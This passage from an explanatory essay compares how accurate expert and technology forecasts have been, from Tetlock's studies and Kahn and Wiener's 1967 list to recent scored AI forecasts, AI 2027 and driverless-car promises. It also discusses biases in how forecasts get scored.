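How the experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many small ones foxes. LeCompte writes in a review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that foxes made better forecasts and hedgehogs predicted too much change. A hedgehog can be a boomster or a doomster, since both may expect dramatic change.

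The experts in the book struggled to beat simple extrapolation. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though it is often remembered as proof of this.

The 2023 study scored longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, but few other studies have tested probability forecasts over such long periods.

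### Audits of older technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts assess the list. They judged about 45 of the forecasts accurate, including business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

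Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but concludes that they probably expected that share to come true. If they had given each forecast a 90 per cent chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one a 50 per cent chance.

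About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computing and communication were right, while no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have expected too much in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

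A list like Kahn and Wiener's can show when forecasters expected too much, but it leaves out inventions they failed to expect. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, included predictions that things would stay the same. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

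*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits Clarke's record of good ideas with inaccurate dates, and suggests using expert judgment to forecast whether something will happen and measured trends to forecast when.

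### Recent AI forecasts

The scored AI forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, though not on every question. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. They expected unusually fast progress, and half predicted that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Todd's figures come from a later panel and from his own forecasts.

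| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
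| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90bn | $100bn by July | Too low |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities of an increase were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Many forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time.

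Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally happened in six to eighteen months. They also had the strongest motive to exaggerate, but anyone who dismissed their forecasts for that reason would have ended up with worse ones.

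AI researchers as a group have not always been too cautious. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and about six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right". Their later errors may reflect an acceleration that few of them expected.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known fast forecast, describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had so far run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would become about 32, and the events of 2027 would run from late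 2027 to mid-2029.

By July their estimate of the pace had risen to about 75 per cent. Their forecasts had also been getting earlier. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the November update, all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave chances ranging from 35 to 65 per cent that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast can be scored in about a year. If it comes true, those who gave 35 per cent will score 0.42 and those who gave 65 per cent will score 0.12. If it does not, the scores will be reversed.

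### Driverless cars and other early forecasts

Forecasts of driverless cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, but it closed its main driverless-car venture in 2022. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced plans for a fleet that could provide a million rides a day by about 2022. In April 2025 it was providing about 250,000 a week, or 36,000 a day. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first service in June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each to monitor safety.

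These were companies' promises about their own products, so they can't be compared directly with a panel's median forecast. But they show that a discount for company leaders' optimism that worked for AI models in 2025 would have been far too small for driverless cars. One likely reason is that a chatbot can be useful while making many mistakes, but a car has to be very reliable before it can carry passengers without a driver. Waymo and Tesla also had to build fleets and get permission to operate, which both take longer than releasing software.

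The yearly *State of AI Report* has also tended to predict events too early. By the 2026 edition, its authors had graded 69 of their one-year forecasts, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. State of AI Report (2026) attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an open issue in the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. In an analysis of the forecasts made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, forecasts about the products and behaviour of companies scored highest, at 75 per cent, and those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38 per cent.

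Neither optimism nor pessimism has therefore been safer across technology as a whole. Forecasts of AI test scores have recently been too slow, while forecasts of driverless fleets were much too fast. A forecaster can correct for past errors within a field and for a particular kind of question, but should not shift every forecast by the same number of years.

### Which forecasts get scored

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes them look too slow. Suppose one person predicts revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year and another predicts $225 billion. If revenue reaches $100 billion in July, the first forecast is already too low, but nobody can tell until December whether the second is too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion was still open in October 2026. Similarly, a prediction that AI will not do something by the end of the year can be proved wrong on any day, but it can't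 be confirmed until the year ends. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions as of 13 August and finds that one has already failed, because AI could play Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old.

The choice of questions also matters. Researchers design AI tests to measure abilities they expect to improve, and they replace a test once models reach the top score. Test scores are easier to forecast from past data than the effects of AI on jobs or wars. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, makes a similar complaint about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with human forecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company says that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and that those that need more judgment are still open.

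The errors in twenty forecasts about AI are also correlated, so the forecasts provide less evidence than twenty independent tests would. A general acceleration raises scores in mathematics, programming and computer security together, and probably revenue too, which means most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress. A slowdown in 2027 could make many of the same forecasters look too optimistic.

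A forecast for 2050 cannot be fully scored before then unless the event happens early. Tetlock's 25-year questions from 1997 were settled only in 2022. He also asked the same group about the chance of nuclear war within 100 years, and those forecasts will not have final scores until 2097.
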